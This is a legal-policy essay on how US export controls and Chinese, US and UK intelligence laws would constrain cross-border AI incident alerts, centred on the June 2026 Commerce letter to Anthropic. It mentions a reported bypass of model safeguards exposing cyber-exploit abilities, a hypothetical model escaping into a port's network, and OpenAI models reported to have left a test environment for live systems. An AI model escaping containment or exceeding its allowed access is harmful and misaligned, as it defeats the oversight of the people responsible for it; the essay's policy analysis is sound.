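American law has no general counterpart to Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. If the lab in the specimen were in San Francisco, it could write to a hospital in Brazil or a regulator in Germany without asking an official for permission to contact them. But US export controls cover information as well as goods, and they can require a company to get a licence before sharing information with a foreigner, even within the United States. In June 2026 the US government extended these controls to a single AI company by letter, with immediate effect and no published rule.

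### How the rules reach information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of American products and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The regulations apply to "items", which means commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Part 772* defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. A paragraph in an incident report can therefore be technology if it explains how to build or run something that the rules control.

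A company may need a licence to "release" such information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. Using a password or decryption key to cause a release requires the same permission as exporting the technology itself. For example, a lab that left an encrypted technical file with an alert channel might need a licence before handing over the password in an emergency.

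Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's guide *Key Definitions* lists oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits as examples of ways to release technology. The separate regulations on military technology are stricter, because they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship.

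A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. The term also covers foreign governments, companies not organised in the United States and, expressly, international organisations. Congress put the same definition in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces. BIS can exempt particular kinds of export from licensing, but only Congress could remove international organisations from the statutory definition.

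If an alert channel were an international organisation, it would therefore be a foreign recipient even with an office in New York. Many of its staff would be foreign recipients either way.

| Who reads the report in New York | Foreign person? | Effect under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| An international organisation | Yes, wherever its office is | A release to a foreign recipient |
| A non-profit incorporated in Delaware | No | None for the organisation, but each foreign employee counts separately |
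| A British analyst on a work visa | Yes | A deemed export to the United Kingdom |
| An analyst born in Iran, now a Canadian citizen | Yes | A deemed export to Canada |
| A Chinese citizen with US permanent residency | No | No deemed export |

A channel could avoid the problem by hiring only US citizens and permanent residents, but Beijing would hardly see it as neutral. A lab could not protect itself by not asking who works at the channel, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A lab that suspected the channel of forwarding reports to a foreign military agency would have a weak legal defense if it sent reports anyway.

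The definitions are much broader than the licensing requirements. Technology generally needs a licence only if the Commerce Control List covers it for that destination, or if the recipient or intended use is restricted. The bare facts of the specimen incident and the advice to close remote login do not explain how to build or run a controlled item. The internal causes (field 6) are riskier, especially if they describe how the lab operates restricted computer chips. The list also uses the category "intrusion software", which covers programs designed to evade monitoring or defeat protective measures to extract data or run outside instructions. Code that the model wrote to enter the port's computers might fit that description. The EAR have exclusions for published information and for responding to cyber incidents, but the lab would have to make sure its message qualified.

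If the lab did need a licence, it could not expect to get one immediately. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications alongside Commerce. When BIS intends to refuse an application, it writes to the applicant, who then has 45 days to persuade BIS to change its decision.

### Classified work and contracts

Classification is a separate barrier. A lab that learns something from a classified government project needs the responsible agency's permission to share it, even if the EAR allow it. Labs may come to hold more classified information. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave national-security and cybersecurity officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for designating "covered frontier models", according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. If a classified test showed that a model could break into port systems,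 its developer might be able to advise a port operator in Singapore to change its passwords but not to explain how it knew of the danger.

Contracts can have a similar effect. A lab running a model inside a bank or a defence company may have promised to keep that customer's incidents confidential. Unlike classification rules, these terms are open to negotiation beforehand, and the lab can ask for an exception that covers urgent warnings.

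### From model weights to whole models

The first attempt to put AI models themselves under export control was the AI Diffusion Rule, a published rule of general application that Commerce issued in January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office. It added the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations to the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

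That May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Even if the rule had survived, it would have had little effect on alerts, since a warning doesn't need to include a model's weights. But a lab could at least have known in advance whether the rule applied, by comparing its training run with a numerical threshold.

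The next control was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that specified exports now need a licence. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security, Commerce does not publish the letters, and they often precede wider public restrictions.

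Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they were the same underlying model, but the public could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 lacked some safeguards and went to fewer users. The letter's main requirement was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by News Times. That included foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices.

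Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the company had disabled both models for everyone by midnight, although its older models remained available. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

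Company staff and officials continued to talk almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption did not extend to Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he cited "significant progress" in the talks. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day.

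As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The last condition reinforces a pattern, also found in China, of the home state hearing about problems first.

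### Why lawyers called the letter novel

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

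Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, when it can't have referred to systems like Fable 5. The letter did not identify any controlled item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

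Treating access as an export was an equally large step. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

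Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend its position. The most promising argument relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay replies that programmers can also work backwards from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. These are good objections, though a court might give officials more latitude on a new technology with obvious uses in cyberattacks.

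The military-intelligence ground was a poor match for a worldwide requirement, because the provision concerns specific countries and Commerce's letter required a licence even for a Canadian accountant. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

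According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. His answer may be enough for the military-intelligence ground, but it is less convincing for the emerging-technology ground, because the statute sets out the process that the representatives asked about.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was less dismissive of the government's position than some other lawyers. He found the framework at least plausible on its face and thought controlling the weights would fit the rules well, but he was more doubtful about controlling access.

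Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued over the order on 23 June. It asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's main argument, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from control. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the government grounds to argue that the case was moot. Public reporting does not show how *Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended, so the case may not have settled whether such letters are legal.

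The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items already subject to the EAR, a power that critics say it lacks. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly give BIS this power. As Mayer Brown describes it, the bill would not make an ordinary written warning an export. But it could affect a safety body that wanted to log in to a lab's model from abroad to reproduce a failure.

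### Could such a letter cover an incident report?

The lawyers who analysed the June letter wrote about access to the models, not incident reports, so the letter's effect on an alert has to be inferred from its wording. The licence requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". A two-page account of something Fable 5 did does not contain the model or let a foreign reader query it. On the most natural reading, Anthropic could have sent the specimen alert to Brazil while the letter was in force.

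Some material in a fuller report is more likely to be controlled. The specimen's internal causes include extracts from the model's reasoning, which are model outputs. Rozenshtein suggests that an output might be "technology" if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay replies, correctly, that the June letter did not mention individual outputs, but Rozenshtein's theory does not depend on the letter. If the logs contained a working attack on a port's computers, the ordinary export rules could apply whether a person or a model had written it.

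A demonstration would have been a much clearer violation than a report. If the UK AI Security Institute had asked to run Fable 5 to see the failure for itself, Anthropic would have needed a licence, because the institute's staff are foreign persons and would have been using the model. The letter would therefore have been less of an obstacle to a body that only reads reports than to one that checks them.

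The letter could also have delayed an alert by keeping engineers away from the models. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use either model without a licence. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The same researchers might be needed to work out what an escaped model had done. Without them, a lab could still legally send a warning, but it might not know what to put in it.

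The next letter might have a wider scope. Section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, including technology. Commerce could name a lab's technical information about a particular weakness and require a licence before the lab shared it with foreigners, if it found an unacceptable risk that the information would reach a hostile military-intelligence service. Officials would probably make that finding easily for detailed instructions on getting past the safeguards of a model that can find unknown software flaws. They would have a much weaker case for controlling a message telling hospitals which addresses to block.

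American labs have disclosed serious incidents. Woodward and Rogoyski describe OpenAI's announcement in July that several of its models had left a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This disclosure, made only weeks after the Anthropic letter, suggests that export controls do not stop labs from describing such events in general terms. It is weaker evidence that labs could send private technical reports to a foreign body.

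### A warning that ended in a shutdown

The Anthropic episode began with a warning about an AI system. According to public reporting that Mayer Brown cites, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave users access to powerful cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Press reports identify the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. People around the world lost access to both models within hours of the letter that followed.

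Officials dispute that the warning caused the shutdown. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. If that account is right, the shutdown happened because Anthropic refused a request, and a lab that reported a flaw and then cooperated would have less to fear.

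That distinction would only partly reassure a lab's lawyers. Without the warning there might have been no request to refuse, and Anthropic thought the request was unjustified. It said the technique was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. A lab preparing an alert may have to describe a weakness before anyone agrees how serious it is, and officials could judge it more serious than the lab's own engineers do.

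The episode is less direct evidence about self-reporting, because Amazon reported another company's flaw and did not have to switch off a product of its own. A lab that reports a flaw in its own model has more to lose, and it may be tempted to fix the problem quietly first. It could also annoy American officials by going to a foreign channel before they had assessed the weakness. If the channel's members include governments, those officials would probably hear about it anyway, and the lab would then have to explain why it had told foreigners first.

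The government gave serious reasons for the June letter. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The official quoted by Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging trust. If the officials were right about the danger, they could not wait months for a new regulation, and a letter was one of the few tools that could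 take effect the same day.

Critics objected to the order's process and breadth. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop new releases across the industry if applied as a general standard. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home.

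Kahn also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its products as if they were munitions. A lab that frankly describes in an alert how dangerous its model is may be supplying evidence for restricting it, and its lawyers could well tone down the alert's severity field as a result.

Four months later, in an interview published on 19 October 2026, The Information asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, where he handles the government's relations with the labs and the way they report incidents. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited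 earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. He also claimed that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents his position as a vow to use executive powers against labs that do not cooperate with the government.

Michael has publicly approved of using export controls on uncooperative companies, though he did not threaten labs for sending warnings abroad. He oversees incident reports, so a lab that wanted to report to an international body against Washington's wishes would be dealing with him. Kessler had also told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government. Spencer Fane had already argued that such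 letters, backed by criminal penalties, make the voluntary scheme coercive in practice.

Suspicion of retaliation makes this pressure harder for a lab to judge. In early March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. On 27 August federal judge Rita Lin struck down the designation and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not concern the export-control letter, but it shows that a lab can win a challenge to a measure the government justifies on national-security grounds. Anthropic waited more than five months for the decision.

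## The case that intelligence laws make a neutral channel impossible

Approval from Beijing or a licence from Washington would let a lab send its alert, but it would not keep the contents from intelligence agencies. China, the United States and Britain can all compel companies to hand over information and forbid them to disclose that they did. An agency might therefore read an alert before the channel receives it, or get a copy later from the company that hosts the channel's email. Whoever runs the channel, any alert could then become a source of intelligence, and any recipient might expose its contents. This argument comes from disputes over telecoms equipment and cloud storage, and applying it to AI alerts is an inference from the laws.

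### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017 and was amended in 2018. The Japan External Trade Organization was still using the 2018 version for its translation when it updated its page in March 2026. The law gives powers to the state security organs, military intelligence and the intelligence branches of the police.

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in a rough English version, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 16 lets officers who have approval and show their credentials question people and inspect or take files. If the lab in the specimen were in Beijing, two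 officers could arrive the morning after the escape, ask the engineers what the model had found in the port's network, and leave with the access logs. Article 7 would then probably stop the lab from telling the channel about the visit.

Article 10 lets the agencies use the "necessary" methods and channels to work at home and abroad. The Chinese text requires them to do so *yifa*, meaning according to law, but the rough English version omits this qualification. The same word appears in Articles 7, 14 and 16, and people who think foreigners exaggerate the law's reach rely on it heavily.

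Other articles also set limits. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 15 requires "strict approval procedures" for technical surveillance. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak commercial secrets and personal information, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. Article 27 allows anyone to report abuses and forbids retaliation. But none of these articles lets a lab delay complying with a demand while someone outside the agencies decides whether it is lawful.

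It isn't clear which law "in accordance with the law" refers to. If it means other statutes, an agency that wants the logs must find a specific power to demand them. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the draft might narrow Article 14 in this way, because it required police and security departments to get approval through strict procedures before obtaining a company's data. Legislators kept that requirement in Article 35 of the final law. However, Article 35 also obliges companies to cooperate, and Article 48 lets the authorities fine a company between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan for refusing. The upper limit is a tenth of the maximum fine for giving data to a foreign law-enforcement body without approval.

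Two related laws add to these duties. Article 41 of the Counter-Espionage Law requires telecoms and internet providers to give "necessary support and assistance" when state security officers investigate espionage (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The National Security Law of 2015 is broader. According to WireScreen, a company that sells research on Chinese businesses, it obliges people and organisations to help the security agencies and keep any state secrets they learn. It also forbids them to support anyone who endangers national security. These duties might cover a lot, since the law's purposes in Article 1 range from defending the political system to ensuring that economic reform goes smoothly (DigiChina, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2015).

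The Counter-Espionage Law could also affect the sender of an alert. Article 4 of the law's Chinese text defines espionage to include colluding with a foreign organisation to unlawfully provide it with data "related to national security and interests", even if that organisation has nothing to do with spying. An alert channel is a foreign organisation, and "unlawfully" could refer to the approval rules. A Beijing engineer who sent the port's logs abroad without clearance might therefore face a spying investigation as well as a fine. Nobody appears to have applied the article to a safety warning, and "collusion" would be an odd description of one, but a prosecutor might disagree.

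### How much the Chinese law adds

American counter-intelligence officials read the National Intelligence Law broadly. *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a notice to companies from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes "affirmative" duties on Chinese and foreign entities to give China's intelligence agencies access or collaborate with them, and says the law may force Chinese employees of American companies to help. The notice also includes a warning not to rely on it for legal analysis, which people who quote it tend to leave out.

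Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese internal security, gives a more careful version of this reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). He argued that the law moved from "defence" to "offence", because the earlier counter-espionage statute mainly required people to prevent spying against China, while the 2017 law requires them to help China gather intelligence. He found nothing in it that allows anyone to refuse. Article 28 punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work with up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution, and does not specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction. Tanner also noted that the final law dropped "enterprises", which a May 2017 draft had listed among those who must assist, but he doubted that this would bring companies much relief, because officers could still approach their staff as citizens.

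Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, replied in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, the American lawyer who runs China Law Translate, made a more detailed case in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He thinks it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people take part in gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law does not define "intelligence". Daum thinks the best guide to the term's meaning is Article 11, which directs the agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers China and involves foreigners, so that the state can prevent or punish it.

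The records behind the specimen alert, which show how a model got into a Singaporean port, do not concern a foreign threat to China, so on Daum's reading they would fall outside the intelligence that Article 11 describes. Tanner relies on Article 2, under which intelligence work informs major state decisions and protects interests as broad as economic and social development. Knowledge of a foreign port's weaknesses could easily serve those purposes. Article 11 does not expressly limit the agencies to the intelligence it describes, so Tanner probably has the better argument on scope. Daum has a good point about penalties if this statute is read alone, but the Data Security Law imposes a fine for refusing to hand over data.

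Daum's larger point, made in his title, is that the argument over wording matters less than it seems. He accepts that nothing in his analysis stops the Chinese state from spying, and that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Robert Williams, then director of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, put this more strongly in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (2020). He found it "inconceivable" that a Chinese company could meaningfully resist a request for data or for help with intelligence work. In his view, even companies that want to be independent cannot credibly show that they are.

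Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, commissioned a 37-page opinion on Chinese law from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission, according to the Financial Times. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote a rebuttal of more than ten pages in March 2019. In a note reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*, he says he did not find the opinion convincing. His basic objection was that it treated statutes as a reliable limit on the government, even though companies cannot make the government obey them. Clarke also mentions that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* adds that Huawei had also cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review carried a disclaimer that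 it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

Daum and Clarke's view of the National Intelligence Law is more discouraging for an alert channel than Tanner's, although people sometimes quote them to calm fears about the law. If the danger came from Article 7, Beijing could exempt AI alerts from it, and other governments could read the exemption. But an exemption would give a foreign recipient little protection if the party-state's power never depended on the article.

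The sides also disagree about whether the duty applies outside China. The Zhong Lun opinion argued that the law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Financial Times quotes Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, saying that China asks its companies to obey local law strictly when abroad. Hoffman and Kania, however, argue in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* that the responsibility applies "regardless of geographic boundaries". Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, concluded in 2019 that the law covers all Chinese citizens and could cover overseas subsidiaries, though it worked from an English translation and did not claim to interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

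Article 7 could affect a channel's own staff. It refers to "citizens" without limiting where they live, so an officer in Beijing could call a Chinese analyst working for the channel in Geneva and ask for her help. Swiss law might forbid her to give it, but she might still find it hard to refuse if her parents lived in Beijing.

### American and British powers

The United States and Britain have no general duty like Article 7, but they have powers that would apply to an alert channel. The best known, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person, with compelled help from American communications companies, as Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains. The San Francisco lab could not have been a target, because it is American. But if it had emailed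 a British analyst at the channel who used an American email service, an agency targeting the analyst could have read the email.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives failed to extend it, but the surveillance did not end. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations, and the directives ordering companies to assist, remain in force until they expire. The court that oversees this surveillance had renewed its approval in March 2026, and the privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) puts the end date in March 2027. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that, in July, legislators were in no hurry to restore the section.

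If the authorisations run out without a replacement, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect the British analyst much better, because nothing in an AI alert suggests that its reader works for a foreign government, unless the channel's staff are on loan from one. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, so a channel's designers can't count on the lapse being permanent.

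National security letters are a narrower tool. The FBI can use one to demand customer details and billing records, but not the text of messages, from a communications company without a judge's approval. It can usually forbid the company to mention the letter. The FBI could therefore send one to the channel's email host to learn which labs had written to the channel and when. This information is sensitive because a burst of messages from one lab suggests an incident. Companies can challenge both the letter and its secrecy order in court. Tanner contrasts this with the Chinese law, which has no procedure for suing over an improper demand.

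The CLOUD Act of 2018 is mainly a law-enforcement statute. It covers data stored abroad, so it would apply to a channel in Geneva that rented storage from an American cloud company. Investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of messages, which requires evidence of a crime, but a model's unauthorised entry into a hospital's computers may well look like a crime.

Britain's counterpart is the technical capability notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister can order a communications company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access to data, which may include removing encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve the notice, and the authorities need a separate warrant before they look at any of the data. The company must not reveal that the notice exists. It can ask for a review, but since a 2024 amendment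 it must not make changes during the review that would reduce the authorities' existing access.

The best-known case involves Apple. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered the company to provide access to the encrypted backups of users anywhere in the world. Later that month Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. It expressed disappointment but could not confirm that it had received an order. Apple then went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, and in April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October the press was reporting a second order, limited to British users.

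| Power | Independent check | Secrecy | Reach abroad | Ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese National Intelligence Law | None before a demand; people can complain of abuse | Those who help must keep intelligence work secret | Disputed; the text covers any organisation or citizen | No stated right |
| US section 702 (lapsed, but existing directives continue) | A court approves the overall procedures each year, without approving each target | Directives and most rulings are secret at first | Targets are foreigners outside the United States | A company can challenge a directive in court; defying a court order is contempt |
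| US national security letters | A court, if the recipient objects | The FBI can usually forbid disclosure | Records held by companies subject to US law | A company can ask a court to cancel the demand or lift the secrecy |
| US CLOUD Act | A judge issues a warrant for the contents of messages | A judge can forbid the company to tell its customer | Data the company controls, wherever it is stored | A company can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand |
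| UK technical capability notices | A judicial commissioner approves the notice | The company may not reveal it without permission | The government can serve notices on foreign companies | Review, then the tribunal |

Western and Chinese intelligence laws do differ in judicial review. The court overseeing section 702 can reject the government's procedures, and Apple's case shows that a company with enough money can bring a secret order into the open. Nothing comparable has surfaced in China. The Western legal powers described here also apply mainly to companies that carry or store communications, whereas Article 7 of the Chinese law applies to every citizen.

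A Brazilian official might find the American safeguards less reassuring, because they protect Americans best. Section 702 was written to let agencies monitor foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears only the government's side on most applications. If "neutral" means that no foreign intelligence service can lawfully obtain the messages, a channel that relies on an American cloud company is not neutral, and neither is one that relies on a Chinese company.

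### Three harms, and the evidence for each

None of this shows that governments would use these powers on AI alerts. No agency is known to have done so, but this is only weak evidence that they wouldn't, because secrecy orders are meant to keep such cases hidden and there have been few alerts to intercept. The closest evidence involves other kinds of information, and it differs depending on the harm.

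One harm is that intelligence agencies mine alerts for ways to attack. The specimen's logs and trigger would be valuable to them for a few days, until everyone had changed their passwords. An agency could use this information without blocking the warning, as long as it read the warning before the port's network staff had finished acting on it.

American agencies use section 702 on a large scale. Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report, gives a figure of hundreds of thousands of foreign targets, and material from the programme contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. With so many targets, the staff of an international body handling news of dangerous AI models may well be among them. But these figures concern intelligence collection in general, and they don't show that an agency has used a safety report to mount an attack.

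The public evidence against China is different, because the best-documented Chinese method is hacking, which does not depend on the National Intelligence Law. In the large data thefts that Williams lists, Chinese hackers broke into American systems, and no Chinese company had to hand anything over. The stolen data included the records of 22 million people from the US government's personnel office and 147 million from the credit agency Equifax. An alert channel would have to defend itself against hacking wherever its staff came from. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee investigated Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, and warned that Chinese law would apparently oblige them to cooperate with requests to use their systems for malicious purposes. It did not establish that their systems had been used this way, and Huawei maintains that no government has ever asked it to do intelligence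 work. China's rules on reporting software flaws provide the closest evidence of a legal duty that supplies information to an intelligence agency.

The Beijing lab's government can get the logs whether or not the lab writes to Geneva, and it may receive much of their content within hours under the incident-reporting rules. The channel adds the risk that other states gain access, for example that an American agency reads a Chinese lab's report. That risk grows with the detail in the message. It is close to nil for the advice to close remote login, because an attacker learns almost nothing from it.

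Intelligence agencies also do defensive work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which would help a British hospital respond to such an intrusion, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The hospital might get its warning sooner because an intelligence agency had read the alert, but it would have no way of knowing what else the agency did with the alert.

A different harm occurs when a government tells a lab to change or withhold an alert. Suppose the escaped model entered the Singaporean port through a flaw that a Chinese agency was already exploiting. The agency would want the lab to leave the flaw out of its message. It could argue that the flaw was now an intelligence secret, which Article 7 would oblige the lab to keep. Article 29 provides for detention or prosecution for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. The Swedish Institute of International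 Affairs' *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025) observes that the newer category of "work secrets" makes such boundaries even vaguer. The channel would then receive an accurate but incomplete message, with no sign that anything had been left out.

An American agency has less power to do this under the laws in the table. A lab that received a national security letter, for example, would still be free to describe the incident. Classification, export controls and informal pressure of the kind that preceded the Anthropic letter could restrict the lab more. Secrecy can also distort a message without anyone editing it. British users learned in February 2025 that Apple was withdrawing a security feature, but Apple could not tell them about the order that had apparently caused the withdrawal.

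There is little public evidence that governments tell firms what to say to international bodies. Williams reports accusations that Beijing expected Chinese companies to vote for Chinese proposals in 3GPP, the body that sets mobile-network standards, whether or not they were technically better. Expecting companies to vote a certain way is less serious than ordering them to falsify a safety warning, but it suggests that a company's statements in an international forum may reflect its government's wishes without any formal demand under an intelligence law.

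The last harm, which requires no misuse, is that recipients may distrust a true alert because they know the sender's government could have tampered with it. If a Chinese lab warned an American power company to change its remote-login settings, the company might wonder who had written the instructions. A Chinese company would have similar doubts about a warning from a lab in San Francisco. The model could still be running while their security teams discussed the warning.

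This harm also has the best evidence behind it, because governments have repeatedly responded to other states' legal powers without waiting for proof that those powers had been used. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 because a foreign government might direct a supplier. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, largely because section 702 lacked adequate limits and Europeans had no effective remedy. The court did not need to find that an agency had misused any particular person's data.

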